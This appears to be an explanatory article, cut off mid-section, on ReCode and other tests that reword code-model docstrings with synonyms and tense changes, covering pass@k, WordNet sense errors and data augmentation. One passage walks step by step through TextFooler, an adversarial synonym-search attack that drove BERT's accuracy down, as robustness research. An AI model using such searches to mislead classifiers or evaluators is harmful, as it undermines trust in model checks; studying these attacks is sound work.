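# Synonym and tense changes in docstrings as robustness tests for code models

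## Docstring prompts and the idea of a rewording test

A code model is a language model that writes program code from a prompt. The prompt is often the opening of a function, with the instruction given in the docstring, a short English description at the top of the function's body. Programmers rarely describe the same function in the same words, so a useful code model should handle different wordings. Researchers test this by rewording docstrings automatically, for instance by swapping in synonyms or changing verb tenses, and then running the code the model writes. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines more than thirty automatic prompt changes into one benchmark, including four that concern synonyms and tense.

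### What the model receives

ReCode takes its prompts from two public sets of short Python tasks. The first is HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks that Chen, Tworek and colleagues released in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote the tasks by hand because their models train on a large part of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many existing exercises. A HumanEval prompt starts with the function's name and arguments (together, the signature), followed by the docstring. In the task `incr_list`, for example, the argument is a list and the docstring is "Return list with elements incremented by 1." The prompt ends with worked examples in the style of a Python session, such as the call `incr_list([1, 2, 3])` with the result `[2, 3, 4]` on the next line. The model then continues the text, which means writing the body of the function.

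The second set, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), comes from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. They paid crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write 974 small tasks, each with a description, a solution and three test cases. The descriptions are usually one sentence long, and some are vague, such as one that asks for the number of squares in a rectangle with no further detail. Austin and colleagues later checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand. On 100 tasks that appear in both the original and edited sets, their model's success rate rose from 63% to 79%. The editing also repaired function signatures and tests, so the gain can't all be attributed to better wording, but the original prompts are clearly an imperfect baseline.

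MBPP's original prompts, unlike HumanEval's, gave the description followed by the three test cases used to grade the program. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translated both sets into other programming languages, objected to showing the tests, so it hid them and added a signature to give the model the function's name. Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, recast MBPP as signature, docstring and worked example. Their version hides the tests only partly, since the one worked example for the function `binomial_coeff` is also one of its three tests. ReCode's MBPP prompts have the same general layout, and those that Wang and colleagues print each contain three worked examples.

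In the printed prompts, the rewording changes the English sentence but leaves these examples unchanged. A model that receives a mangled sentence still has the function's name, its arguments and the correct answers in the examples.

### How a program passes or fails

A unit test calls the finished function with a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per task on average, and MBPP has three. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its task.

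Code models often pick each next token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so one prompt can yield a working program on one run and a faulty one on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the unit tests. They generate n programs for a task, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

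where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct program. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of them include only failing programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If all ten programs for a second task fail, that task scores 0 and pass@5 averaged over the two tasks is about 0.46. Chen and colleagues use 200 programs per task to keep the estimate steady. They also show that calculating pass@5 from pass@1 alone, as 1 − 0.7⁵ (0.83) for the first task, gives a biased estimate.

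Random token sampling complicates a rewording test because results can change even when the prompt doesn't. Chen and colleagues report a 0.17 chance that a single program from their 12-billion-parameter Codex model solves one HumanEval task, which involves summing certain odd numbers in a list. In two runs on the same prompt, one program would pass and the other fail about 28% of the time. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token, so repeated runs should give the same output. (Austin and colleagues describe it as sampling with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at 0.0.) Wang and colleagues use greedy decoding for their main comparisons. With one program per prompt, n and k are both 1, and pass@1 is the share of tasks that the model solves.

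### One sentence, four rewrites

Wang and colleagues illustrate the rewrites with an MBPP task that requires a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. The table shows the part of the sentence that changes.

| Rewrite | Wording of the docstring |
|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | "find all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" |
| Synonym insertion | "find **discover** all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" |
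| Synonym substitution | "find all words which **equal** at least 4 character long in a **chain**" |
| Tense transformation, past | "find all words which **was** at least 4 characters long in a string" |
| Tense transformation, future | "find all words which **will be** at least 4 characters long in a string" |

The synonyms come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. Software randomly picks which words to change, so one docstring can produce many synonym versions, whereas each tense transformation produces only one.

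None of the four results is good English. "Will be" is merely strange. "Was" doesn't agree with the plural "words", though no reader would mistake the task. Insertion produces a stutter but keeps the original verb, so nothing is lost. Substitution is riskier because it replaces "string", which in programming means a piece of text, with "chain", a synonym for some other kind of string. A programmer could probably still work out what to write from "character long" and the worked examples, but it would take much more effort than with the other three rewrites.

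### The inference and its two premises

A rewording test gives a code model two prompts that describe the same program. If the model succeeds on only one of them, the wording made the difference. Wang and colleagues give an example from MBPP in which the task is to decide whether all the numbers in a list are different. The original prompt asks, clumsily, whether the numbers "are different from each other are not". InCoder-6B, an openly available code model, still wrote a correct program, which returns true if the length of the list equals the number of distinct values in it. Wang and colleagues then used software to translate the sentence into German and back, which produced a cleaner request to see if all numbers "differ from each other". Given this prompt, the model wrote the same comparison with "not equal" in place of "equal". The new program returns false for the list 1, 5, 7, 9, although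 the prompt includes that list as a worked example with the answer true. Back-translation is not one of the four rewrites in the table, but the same logic applies to all of them.

*On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (2023), a study of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, is motivated by the concern that two developers who describe the same function differently could receive different recommendations. Both recommendations might work, however. The rewording test relies on unit tests, which register a change only when the new wording produces a failing program in place of a working one, or the reverse.

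The inference needs two premises. First, the rewrite must leave the task unchanged, and a single word can break this condition. *NLPerturbator* (2024), a later study of reworded prompts, describes a rewriter that replaced "odd", in a task about odd numbers, with a synonym for a different sense of the word. A program that fails the unit tests after such a swap may be a reasonable answer to the prompt the model received. The Copilot study checked its automatic paraphrases by hand and set aside those that were not equivalent. Wang and colleagues had human annotators rate a sample of their rewrites.

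The second premise, which is easier to overlook, is that the failure must be more than a reaction to any edit at all. Wang and colleagues report anecdotally that one extra space in a line can sometimes make a code model generate a completely different program. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which removes randomness only between runs on the same prompt. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a trivial edit can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. If a model fails as often after a stray space as after a synonym, its synonym failures are poor evidence of how it handles synonyms. A synonym test should therefore include a comparison with edits that leave every word intact. ReCode has an edit that randomly adds and deletes single spaces, but it can also join two words or split one.

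Passing a rewording test does not show that a model relies on the meaning of the description, since it might recognise a familiar exercise and hardly need the description. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) reports that replacing words with synonyms did not significantly change how often the models solved the problems, contrary to what the researchers had expected. But when they reversed what a problem asked for, some of the generated programs still solved the original problem. Stability under rewording is much less impressive if a model's answers also stay the same when the task changes, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) does this for a system built for programming contests and finds a better pattern, in which the solve rate drops sharply for related but different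 problems and changes little when only the description of the same problem changes.

### Why code suits the test

Rewording tests are harder to score for prose than for code. If a model summarises an article differently after a synonym swap, someone has to judge whether the new summary is worse, and judges differ. Wang and colleagues identify this subjectivity as the main obstacle to measuring robustness in text generation. A computer can check generated code by running it, so scoring it doesn't depend on such judgements.

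The older alternative was to compare the generated code with a reference solution, using a text-overlap score from machine translation such as BLEU. Chen and colleagues found that this works badly because the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher. Some rewording studies still report such scores next to the test results. *MoT* (2025), a paper on a prompting method, replaces words such as "calculate" with "compute" in HumanEval prompts and tracks pass@1, BLEU and edit distance, a count of character changes. BLEU and edit distance can show how much a program's text changed, but only pass@1 indicates whether the program still works.

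An objective verdict can still be wrong, because a few tests cannot cover every input. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% across the models it covered. Weak tests can mislead a rewording test in two ways. The model might write a correct program for the original docstring and a subtly wrong one for the reworded version, and if both pass, the failure is missed. Or the original program might have been wrong but passed by luck, so that when the model fails after rewording, the change appears to have broken a correct program. I know of no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

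### Random rewrites and adversarial search

Software makes the rewrites in the table without checking how any model responds, whereas an adversarial attack searches for wording that makes a particular model fail.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which uses such a search to attack text classifiers. Given a film review that a model correctly labels as positive, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the model's confidence falls. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards any that have the wrong part of speech or are estimated to change the sentence's meaning too much, and tries the rest on the model. If one flips the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The average number of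 queries per text ranged from 123 for short film reviews to 4,403 for long news articles. On film reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 86.0% to 11.5%.

That is a large drop, but a successful search mainly shows that a damaging wording exists. It provides little evidence of how often a programmer would happen to write one, which random rewrites come closer to estimating.

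Search also makes the first premise less likely to hold. A procedure that tries synonyms until the model errs tends to select words that change the meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, asked crowdworkers to rate individual word swaps from four attacks, including TextFooler, and estimated from the ratings that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning. The estimate treats the swaps within a text as independent, and it depends on how high a rating a swap needs to count as preserving meaning. Even so, by this estimate few of those successes are evidence against the model. The figure does not apply to random rewrites, which are not selected for making the model err. But one of the four attacks took its synonyms from WordNet, as ReCode does, and the crowdworkers often found that those words matched a sense of the original word that did not fit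 the context.

Wang and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of ReCode, arguing that it is hard to keep the results natural and that the search often takes more computation. Random rewrites also let a benchmark test every model on the same reworded prompts.

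## Synonym and tense rewriting in language research, up to early 2022

Before the ReCode benchmark, language researchers had used synonym and tense rewrites similar to its own to enlarge small training sets, attack text classifiers and control the style of generated sentences. Those uses can tolerate a fair amount of damage to a sentence, much more than a coding test can.

### Words, senses and synonym sets

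WordNet, the usual source of synonyms for these rewrites, comes from a Princeton University group led by the psychologist George Miller. It groups nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs separately into sets of synonyms, each with a short definition. A word with several senses belongs to several sets. Links connect narrow terms to broader ones, such as "spoon" to "cutlery".

The noun "string" shows why this structure causes trouble for a rewriter. The table gives five of its senses.

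| Sense of "string" | Other words in the set |
|---|---|
| A lightweight cord | twine |
| A series of related things, as in a string of islands | train |
| A necklace of threaded objects, as in a string of beads | chain, strand |
| A cord that closes the opening of a bag | drawstring, drawing string |
| A sequence of characters or other symbols | none |

Programmers use the last sense of "string", and WordNet has no synonym for it, so any WordNet synonym that replaces "string" in a docstring comes from another sense. In ReCode's regular-expression example, "string" became "chain", which is a synonym for the necklace sense. In the same sentence, "are" became "equal", which is a synonym for the arithmetic sense of "be".

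Software would have to work out which sense the sentence uses to avoid such errors, and simple rewriters skip that step. Checking the part of speech helps a little, since it rules out the verb senses of "string", such as threading beads, but it doesn't distinguish between the noun senses. "List" has the same problem, because WordNet also groups it with "tilt" and "lean", from the listing of a ship. Programming has borrowed many common words, which tend to have the most senses.

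### Rewriting to enlarge a training set

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of existing examples to a training set. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, proposed four simple ways to do this for text classifiers, under the name Easy Data Augmentation. Two of them swap or delete words, and the other two use WordNet synonyms:

- **Synonym replacement:** pick n words at random, skipping very common ones such as "the" (stop words), and replace each with a randomly chosen synonym.
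- **Random insertion:** pick a random word that is not a stop word, choose one of its synonyms at random and insert it at a random position in the sentence. Do this n times.

Long sentences can absorb more changes than short ones, so Wei and Zou tie the number of changes to the length of the sentence:

n = αl

Here l is the number of words in the sentence and α is roughly the share of them to change. With α = 0.1, a 20-word sentence gets two changes.

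Their example is a line from a film review: "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life." Synonym replacement turns "sad" into "lamentable" and "back roads" into "backward road", which again uses the wrong sense. Random insertion puts "funniness", a synonym of "comedy", between "on" and "the". ReCode's example of synonym insertion is less disruptive because the new word is next to the word it came from ("find discover"), so a reader can see where it belongs.

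Wei and Zou trained two kinds of neural network on five classification datasets, with and without the altered copies. The copies raised average accuracy by 3.0 percentage points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 points with the full datasets. An α of about 0.1 worked best across the four operations. Replacing many more words than that hurt performance, which Wei and Zou attributed to sentences losing their identity. Insertion was less sensitive to α, possibly because it keeps the original words in order.

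To test whether the altered sentences kept their meaning, Wei and Zou trained a network to separate statements in favour of something from statements against it. They gave the network nine altered copies of each test sentence and plotted its internal representations. The copies landed close to their originals, so they concluded that most had kept their labels. This is fairly weak evidence, since it shows how one network treats the copies and not how a person would read them. Keeping the label is also a low standard, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly favourable. An altered docstring has to preserve details such as whether the task concerns odd numbers.

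A few spoiled sentences in a training set are acceptable if the classifier improves overall, but in a test each one can count as a failure by the model. Wei and Zou proposed their operations only for training, and even there they expected little benefit for pretrained models such as BERT.

### Synonym attacks and their critics

Synonym attacks use much more careful methods to choose words. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, takes its candidates from word embeddings rather than WordNet. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers so that software can calculate how similar two words are. A candidate needs a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word, on a scale where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had tuned for finding synonyms. But each word has only one list of numbers, so this step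 can't distinguish "string" meaning cord from "string" meaning text.

To catch the resulting errors, TextFooler checks whether the meaning has changed by using a separate model to turn whole sentences into lists of numbers, then comparing them. This check works less well on short texts. In film reviews averaging 20 words, the attack on BERT changed 16.7% of the words, or about three per review, and the average similarity score was 0.65. In reviews averaging 215 words, it changed 6.1% and the score was 0.86. MBPP's one-sentence descriptions are much closer in length to the short reviews.

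Later attacks were designed to produce better English. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports that its attack made at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler and reduced the classifiers' accuracy more. It also acknowledges that some of its replacement words are not synonyms of the originals.

Findings on whether such attacks preserve meaning depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Jin and colleagues generated adversarial versions of 100 sentences for each of two tasks and had two native English speakers judge each item. The judges rated grammar from 1 to 5, classified the texts, and marked each altered sentence as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to its source. Jin and colleagues concluded that the altered sentences were similar in meaning and grammatically acceptable.

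Morris and colleagues, however, found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that 38% of the texts altered by TextFooler and one other synonym attack contained new grammatical errors. Their surveys also indicated that preserving meaning would require much stricter similarity limits. When they applied stricter limits on meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. In 2021, Hauser and colleagues concluded that almost no successful attacks preserved meaning.

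Part of the disagreement comes from what the judges saw. Someone comparing two 20-word film reviews may call them similar despite one odd replacement. Hauser and colleagues showed people the individual word swaps, where a mismatch is obvious. For docstrings, it would be better to judge whether a programmer would still write the same function. Word-level ratings probably reflect this more closely, because a single word often determines the whole requirement, but they may be too strict when worked examples make the intended meaning clear.

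### Changing the tense

Tense transformation developed separately, in research on controlling the style of generated text. Logeswaran, Lee and Bengio (2018), in *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls*, trained a neural network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen tense, voice, mood or sentiment. The network's encoder turns the sentence into a numerical summary of its content, and its decoder writes a new sentence from that summary and a set of labels such as "past tense".

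Pairs of sentences that differ only in tense are scarce, so the network learned without them. During training, it rewrote a sentence with different labels, mixed the content summaries of the original and the rewrite, and learned to reconstruct the original from the mixture. This discouraged it from dropping content. A second network learned to distinguish real sentences with the correct labels from generated or mislabelled ones, which pushed the first network towards natural sentences that matched the requested labels.

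The tense came out as requested in 98% of cases, but that figure does not measure whether the rest of the sentence was preserved. Logeswaran and colleagues did have people judge this for changes of sentiment. The judges found the requested sentiment in 92.8% of the sentences but the right content in only 55.1%. Tense is presumably easier to separate from content than sentiment is, so tense rewrites may preserve content better.

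Logeswaran and colleagues define content as the information that the labels do not capture. If tense is a label, changing it cannot count as a loss of content, even if the meaning changes. This is harmless for most docstrings, since a function that finds long words does the same job whatever tense describes it. It would matter for a function that checks whether a payment has arrived, because a change of tense could make the docstring ask for a check of whether the payment will arrive.

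Later tools changed tense with much cruder methods. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented a toolkit for testing language models, with 20 general rewrites and 60 for specific tasks. Its developers give the example of changing "He is studying NLP" to "He has studied NLP" and describe the meaning as largely intact, although the second sentence suggests that he has finished. The code finds the verbs, looks each one up in a stored list of verb forms and picks a replacement from the list. It doesn't aim for a particular tense or check that the verb agrees with its subject. The developers wrote in a source code comment that the "transformed sentence will have syntax errors", and a note beside it lists verb alignment as work still to do.

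Gui and colleagues also had three native speakers rate 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each rewrite and task, scoring plausibility and grammar from 1 to 5. In reading-comprehension passages, tense changes lowered the grammar score from 3.76 to 3.56, a small drop for a method that its developers expect to break the syntax. Unaltered text scored well below 5, which suggests that the raters were not using the scale very precisely. Gui and colleagues took the results as evidence that people can accept the rewritten text. The scores support that conclusion for readability, but the raters did not judge whether the two texts meant the same thing.

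### NL-Augmenter, the shared library

By 2021, these rewrites were spread across many separate tools. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) collected 117 rewrites in one library, along with 23 filters that select parts of a dataset. The project was run as an open workshop, where participants submitted working Python code in return for co-authorship. The resulting collection is very mixed, with synonym insertion, synonym substitution and tense change sharing an interface with rewrites that translate a sentence into Pig Latin or give it the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*.

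Dhole and colleagues briefly describe three rewrites. Synonym insertion adds synonyms of randomly selected words, skipping stop words and punctuation. Synonym substitution replaces some words with WordNet synonyms. The tense rewrite changes a sentence's tense, for example from simple present to simple past, and they credit the idea to Logeswaran and colleagues.

In the journal version of the paper, Dhole and colleagues write that the reviewers of contributions almost always accepted rule-based rewrites built on well-studied resources such as WordNet, because of their high precision and the variety of synonyms they offer. The lookup for "string" suggests that the reviewers were too confident. WordNet groups words precisely by sense, but a rewriter can't benefit from that precision unless it identifies which sense the text uses.

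The library also uses a looser standard of sameness than a coding test needs. Dhole and colleagues deliberately replaced strict logical equivalence with what linguists call quasi-paraphrase, and extended it to cover noise, human errors and artificial text that people can still understand. This suits a library that serves many language tasks, but a program that treats "at least four" as "more than four" will fail its unit tests.

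To help users choose, the contributors tagged many of the rewrites by how they affect meaning. Dhole and colleagues then tested four models on classification tasks, rewriting a random 20% of the validation data each time. The results for two of the models are typical:

| Tag | Average drop, film-review sentiment | Average drop, inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning always preserved | 9.8% | 11.2% |
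| Meaning possibly changed | 5.5% | 4.8% |

One would expect the opposite, since changing the meaning should make a model more likely to fail. Dhole and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including noisy rewrites, inconsistent tagging and models that rely on surface patterns. Another likely factor is that a rewrite can preserve the meaning for a human reader while making the text unrecognisable to a model. For example, swapping letters for similar-looking ones cut one sentiment model's accuracy from 94% to 56%. Whole-word rewrites did far less damage, with an average drop of 4.4% for the inference model. Dhole and colleagues call their analysis shallow, and averages over such different rewrites are weak evidence about synonyms or tense in particular.

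Tang, Kocyigit and Wijaya (2022) used the library in *AugCSE* to train a model that represents sentences as numbers. They list synonym substitution as "highly meaning preserving" and tense change as a "possible meaning alteration". This order is reasonable for general English, because tense places an event in time and a good synonym changes very little. It is wrong for the regular-expression docstring, where the tense change to "will be" does less harm than the synonym "chain".

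### First uses on program-writing tasks

Researchers first applied synonym changes to program writing in text-to-SQL, where a model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The model also receives the names of the database's tables and columns. In 2021, Gan and colleagues released Spider-Syn, a reworded version of the Spider benchmark. People reworded the questions by hand, replacing words that referred to table or column names with synonyms that someone might plausibly use.

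The strongest of the main models that Gan and colleagues tested, RAT-SQL combined with BERT, fell from about 70% accuracy to about 48% with the synonyms. They attribute the drop to the models' reliance on matching words in the question to identical words in the database. If a column is called "country" and the question says "nation", the match is lost. This is a real weakness, and because people chose the synonyms, the rewording is much less likely to have changed the task. Still, the drop doesn't estimate the effect of random synonyms, because Gan and colleagues replaced exactly the words on which the models depended. They also scored each query by comparing it with a reference query rather than by running it.

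The AlphaCode study of early 2022 ran the generated programs and tested several changes to problem descriptions, including synonym substitution. Replacing words with synonyms had relatively little effect on how often the system solved a problem, while deleting words or leaving the problem badly defined had a larger effect.

Differences between the tasks could explain why this result seems to contradict Spider-Syn. AlphaCode solves programming-contest problems, whose descriptions often run to several paragraphs and include sample inputs and outputs. The rest of the text can usually clarify one odd word, and the solution doesn't depend on matching that word to the name of a database column. AlphaCode also generates many candidate programs for each problem and submits only a few, so a rewording can spoil a large share of the candidates without changing the final result. A model that writes a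 single program from a one-sentence docstring has much less protection against a bad synonym.

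## How ReCode rewrote docstrings in 2022

ReCode uses mostly short docstrings and, in its main comparisons, a single program per prompt, which leaves code models more exposed to changes in wording. Fourteen researchers, most of them at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, released the benchmark in December 2022 and published it at ACL, a leading conference on language research, in July 2023. Wang and colleagues thought the AlphaCode study's robustness test was too limited. It tried only a few kinds of change, and it generated a massive number of programs for each problem, which they considered unrealistic.

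Wang and colleagues required each change to occur naturally in practice and to preserve the meaning of the prompt. The changes fall into four categories, which cover docstrings, function names, the syntax of half-written code and the format of that code. They took all ten docstring changes from NL-Augmenter, the library of text rewrites, and customised them for code. Four of the ten are the synonym and tense rewrites. Others add typing errors, random capitals or stray spaces, or translate the docstring into German and back. Another alters word endings at random, which also changes some tenses. Its version of the regular-expression docstring begins "Writes a functions to found all word".

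The four synonym and tense rewrites don't meet the first condition equally well. Substitution imitates two programmers who choose different words for the same thing. The future tense is also realistic, since HumanEval's docstring for `sum_squares` contains the phrase "will take a list of integers". Insertion is harder to defend, because a programmer might leave "find discover" behind after a half-finished edit, but that can't be common. However, insertion rarely risks violating the second condition, because the original word stays in the sentence.

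### Which words the software may change

Each rewrite follows the same procedure:

1. Extract the docstring's sentences from the prompt.
2. Parse the prompt together with the reference solution, using tree-sitter, a tool that breaks source code into its grammatical parts. Collect the names of functions, variables and types.
3. Rewrite the sentences, leaving those names alone.
4. Put the new sentences back into the prompt.

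Wang and colleagues added the second step because the library, designed for ordinary English, damaged code inside docstrings. In their example, "Create a list a[][]" could become "Create a list [a][]", which no longer refers properly to the variable `a`. The extra step identifies `a` as a variable and `list` as a type, and leaves both unchanged.

The HumanEval task `change_base` is an example with a longer docstring. Its function takes the arguments `x` and `base` and converts a number to another numerical base. Wang and colleagues print the full docstring, which begins "Change numerical **base** of input number **x** to **base**" (protected words in bold). The software also protects "base" in the last sentence, which limits the base to numbers below 10.

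If ReCode didn't protect the word "base", a synonym rewrite could replace it with "foundation", and the docstring would no longer match the argument's name. ReCode also protects the function's name, but only as the whole string `change_base`, so the separate word "change" can still be rewritten.

The software matches words by spelling, regardless of meaning, so the protection is somewhat accidental. In another HumanEval task, `truncate_number`, the argument is called `number`, so the ordinary English word "number" is protected. In `change_base`, the same word can be replaced. Protection also depends on the reference solution, which the model never receives, so two equally correct solutions can lead to different rewrites of the same sentence. For example, the docstring of `sum_squares` asks for "the sum of all entries". If the reference solution calls Python's built-in function `sum`, that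 word is protected, but a solution that adds up the entries in a loop might leave it unprotected.

### The rules for synonyms and tense

Synonym insertion picks words at random with a probability of 0.35, skipping punctuation and stop words, and puts a WordNet synonym beside each one. Synonym substitution uses the same probability but replaces the word. Wang and colleagues chose 0.35 for insertion because the filter for protected names left many attempts without a result. They chose it for substitution to balance natural wording against a reasonable rate of successful changes.

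The rate of 0.35 is high next to the one word in ten that worked best for Wei and Zou, although the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Wei and Zou count stop words in the length of the sentence. At this rate, a typical docstring can easily get two or three changes. The regular-expression docstring has at least seven content words that WordNet lists: "write", "function", "find", "words", "characters", "long" and "string". If the software selects each word independently and always finds a synonym, about 2.5 of the seven will change on average, and the chance that none changes is 0.65⁷, or about 5%.

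Short docstrings are more likely to stay unchanged, and an unchanged docstring doesn't test robustness. In `incr_list`, whose docstring is "Return list with elements incremented by 1", the signature gives the argument's type as `list`, so "list" is protected. That leaves three content words, and the chance that none of them changes is 0.65³, or about 27%.

To reduce the role of luck, Wang and colleagues make five versions of each docstring for every random transformation, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random choices). The two tense transformations, which convert the docstring's sentences to the past or the future tense, involve no random choices, so each gives the same text every time.

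Wang and colleagues released a standard set of reworded HumanEval and MBPP prompts, so anyone can repeat the test on the same wording. The released code also has a command that prints the rewritten prompts one at a time, which helps because readers can easily spot many of the errors that a score doesn't show.

### One docstring through all four rewrites

The regular-expression task is a useful example because Wang and colleagues print its docstring after every rewrite. The sentence begins "Write a function to find all words" and ends "by using regex" (short for regular expression). The function's name, `find_char_long`, doesn't appear whole in the sentence, so it doesn't protect any of the words there. The table shows what happens to the five words that matter most, with changes in bold.

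| Original | Synonym insertion | Synonym substitution | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Write | Write | Write | Write |
| find | find **discover** | find | find | find |
| are | are | **equal** | **was** | **will be** |
| characters | characters | **character** | characters | characters |
| string | string | **chain** | string | string |

In this version, synonym insertion adds a word only beside "find". The added word, "discover", fits the sense of "find" well enough, but the result is ungrammatical. Insertion skips stop words, so it can't add anything beside "are".

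Synonym substitution replaces three words. Two of the replacements, "equal" and "chain", are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. "Equal" also replaces a stop word, which substitution, unlike insertion, evidently doesn't skip. The third change turns "characters" into "character", which isn't a synonym. WordNet lists nouns in the singular, so the software probably looked up the plural, got the singular back and treated it as a different word.

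Wang and colleagues don't describe a step for working out which sense of a word a sentence uses, and neither do Dhole and colleagues in their short account of the library's version. The printed result suggests that there isn't an effective one. Choosing synonyms at random would work better for some common docstring words than for "string". For example, WordNet gives "function" a computing sense, with synonyms such as "routine" and "procedure". But it also lists the sense of a social event, so a random choice could change "write a function" to "write an affair".

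The past-tense version changes only "are" to "was". The correct form is "were", because the verb's subject, "which", refers to the plural "words". The error may have occurred because "which" has the same form in the singular and plural, so software that doesn't trace it back to "words" can't identify the need for a plural verb.

**Future tense.** "Are" becomes "will be", which is grammatical and doesn't need to agree with anything.

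Both tense transformations leave "Write" and "to find" unchanged, so the software has to distinguish between kinds of verb. It probably does this using spaCy, a library that labels each word's part of speech and role in the sentence, since the installation instructions from Wang and colleagues include a small English model for it. Skipping the imperative is sensible because "Wrote a function to find all words" would read like a note about finished work rather than an instruction.

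The tense changes may have very little to alter, because docstrings are full of imperatives and infinitives, neither of which shows past or future tense. The MBPP task `remove_lowercase` has the docstring "Write a function to remove lowercase substrings from a given string", which contains no other verb that could take a tense. If the software treats this sentence as it treats the regular-expression one, both tense versions will be identical to the original, and under greedy decoding the model should then write the same program. Every task of this kind makes a model look less sensitive to tense than it might be, because it counts towards the average without testing anything. One printed example doesn't show how the software handles imperatives in general, so anyone who uses the tense scores should first count how many docstrings changed.

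### Why "string" could become "chain"

The protection of type names doesn't cover the word "string", even though a string is one of Python's basic types. The software collects names as they appear in the code, where that type is called `str`. The word "list" is protected because Python's name for a list is `list`.

The docstring for the `change_base` task also names a type differently from the code. It asks for a "string representation", and a correct program that Wang and colleagues show for the task produces the text by calling `str`. Similarly, Python writes "integer" as `int`.

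Variable names also do little to protect the word "string" in a docstring, because programmers tend to give string arguments short names. In `remove_Occ`, an MBPP task about deleting characters, the string is called `s`, and in `remove_lowercase` it is called `str1`.

Bad synonyms for "string" matter because the word is so common. It appears in three of the four MBPP docstrings printed in the ReCode paper. If the software picks "string" with a probability of 0.35 in each of five versions, and replaces it whenever it is picked, the chance that at least one version replaces the word is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. WordNet has no synonym for the programming sense of "string", so a test that requires success on all five versions will expose the model to a bad synonym on most tasks that mention a string. This is evidence against treating substitution as harmless by design, however the models respond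 to it.

A short list of protected English names for programming types would fix this problem, but it would leave fewer words to change. The problem also depends on the programming language. C++ has a type called `string`, so the same matching procedure could protect the word whenever the type appears in the code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReCode covers only Python. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) later compared models across several languages, changing docstrings, function names, syntax and format.

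### What the model still receives

In a docstring test, the model has to write the whole function body, with no partial code to start from. Only the docstring changes, and the rest of the prompt repeats some of the information in it. The name `find_char_long` contains "find", "long" and an abbreviation of "character", so a model can still infer that the task involves characters when "string" becomes "chain". The name `remove_lowercase` describes nearly the whole task, and the argument `str1` indicates that the input is text. Some HumanEval signatures also declare types, such as the one for `truncate_number`, which takes and returns a `float`, Python's type for decimal numbers.

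ReCode changes function names in a separate test, which turns `find_char_long` into `discover_char_long` and updates any mention of the name in the docstring. Keeping the two tests apart makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. It also makes the docstring test milder in one respect than real differences between programmers, because someone who described the task differently would probably choose a different function name too.

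The worked examples help most when a synonym is wrong. In `remove_lowercase`, the input "PYTHon" gives "PYTH", and a model could probably write the function from that and the name alone. But HumanEval doesn't always separate its examples from the description so clearly. In `sum_squares` they are ordinary sentences, such as "For lst = [1,2,3] the output should be 6". If the software extracts these along with the description, it could reword the text around the numbers.

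Even intact examples don't always define the task. The docstring of `remove_Occ` asks for a function that removes the "first and last occurrence" of a character from a string. The prompt gives three examples:

- Removing "l" from "hello" gives "heo".
- Removing "a" from "abcda" gives "bcd".
- Removing "P" from "PHP" gives "H".

In all three examples, the character occurs exactly twice, so deleting every occurrence gives the same result as deleting only the first and last. The results differ for a word such as "banana", where removing the first and last "a" leaves "bnan" and removing every "a" leaves "bnn". Only the sentence specifies which program to write. If a synonym obscured "first and last", a model that followed the examples would write the wrong program, which would still pass unit tests that used only words in which the character occurs twice.

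## How ReCode counts a failure

ReCode counts a task as solved only if the model writes a correct program for all five versions of the docstring, so a bad synonym in one version can make the whole task count as a failure. Wang and colleagues define three scores based on this rule and recommend reporting all of them.

### One program per prompt

Greedy decoding, which gives one program per prompt, is the simplest case. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, and the software makes s versions of each docstring with one kind of rewrite. The model writes one program for the original prompt and one for each version, and the unit tests check them all. The scores need three counts:

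- **R** is the number of tasks for which all s versions lead to a correct program.
- **L** (lost) is the number of tasks that the model solves from the original prompt but fails on at least one version.
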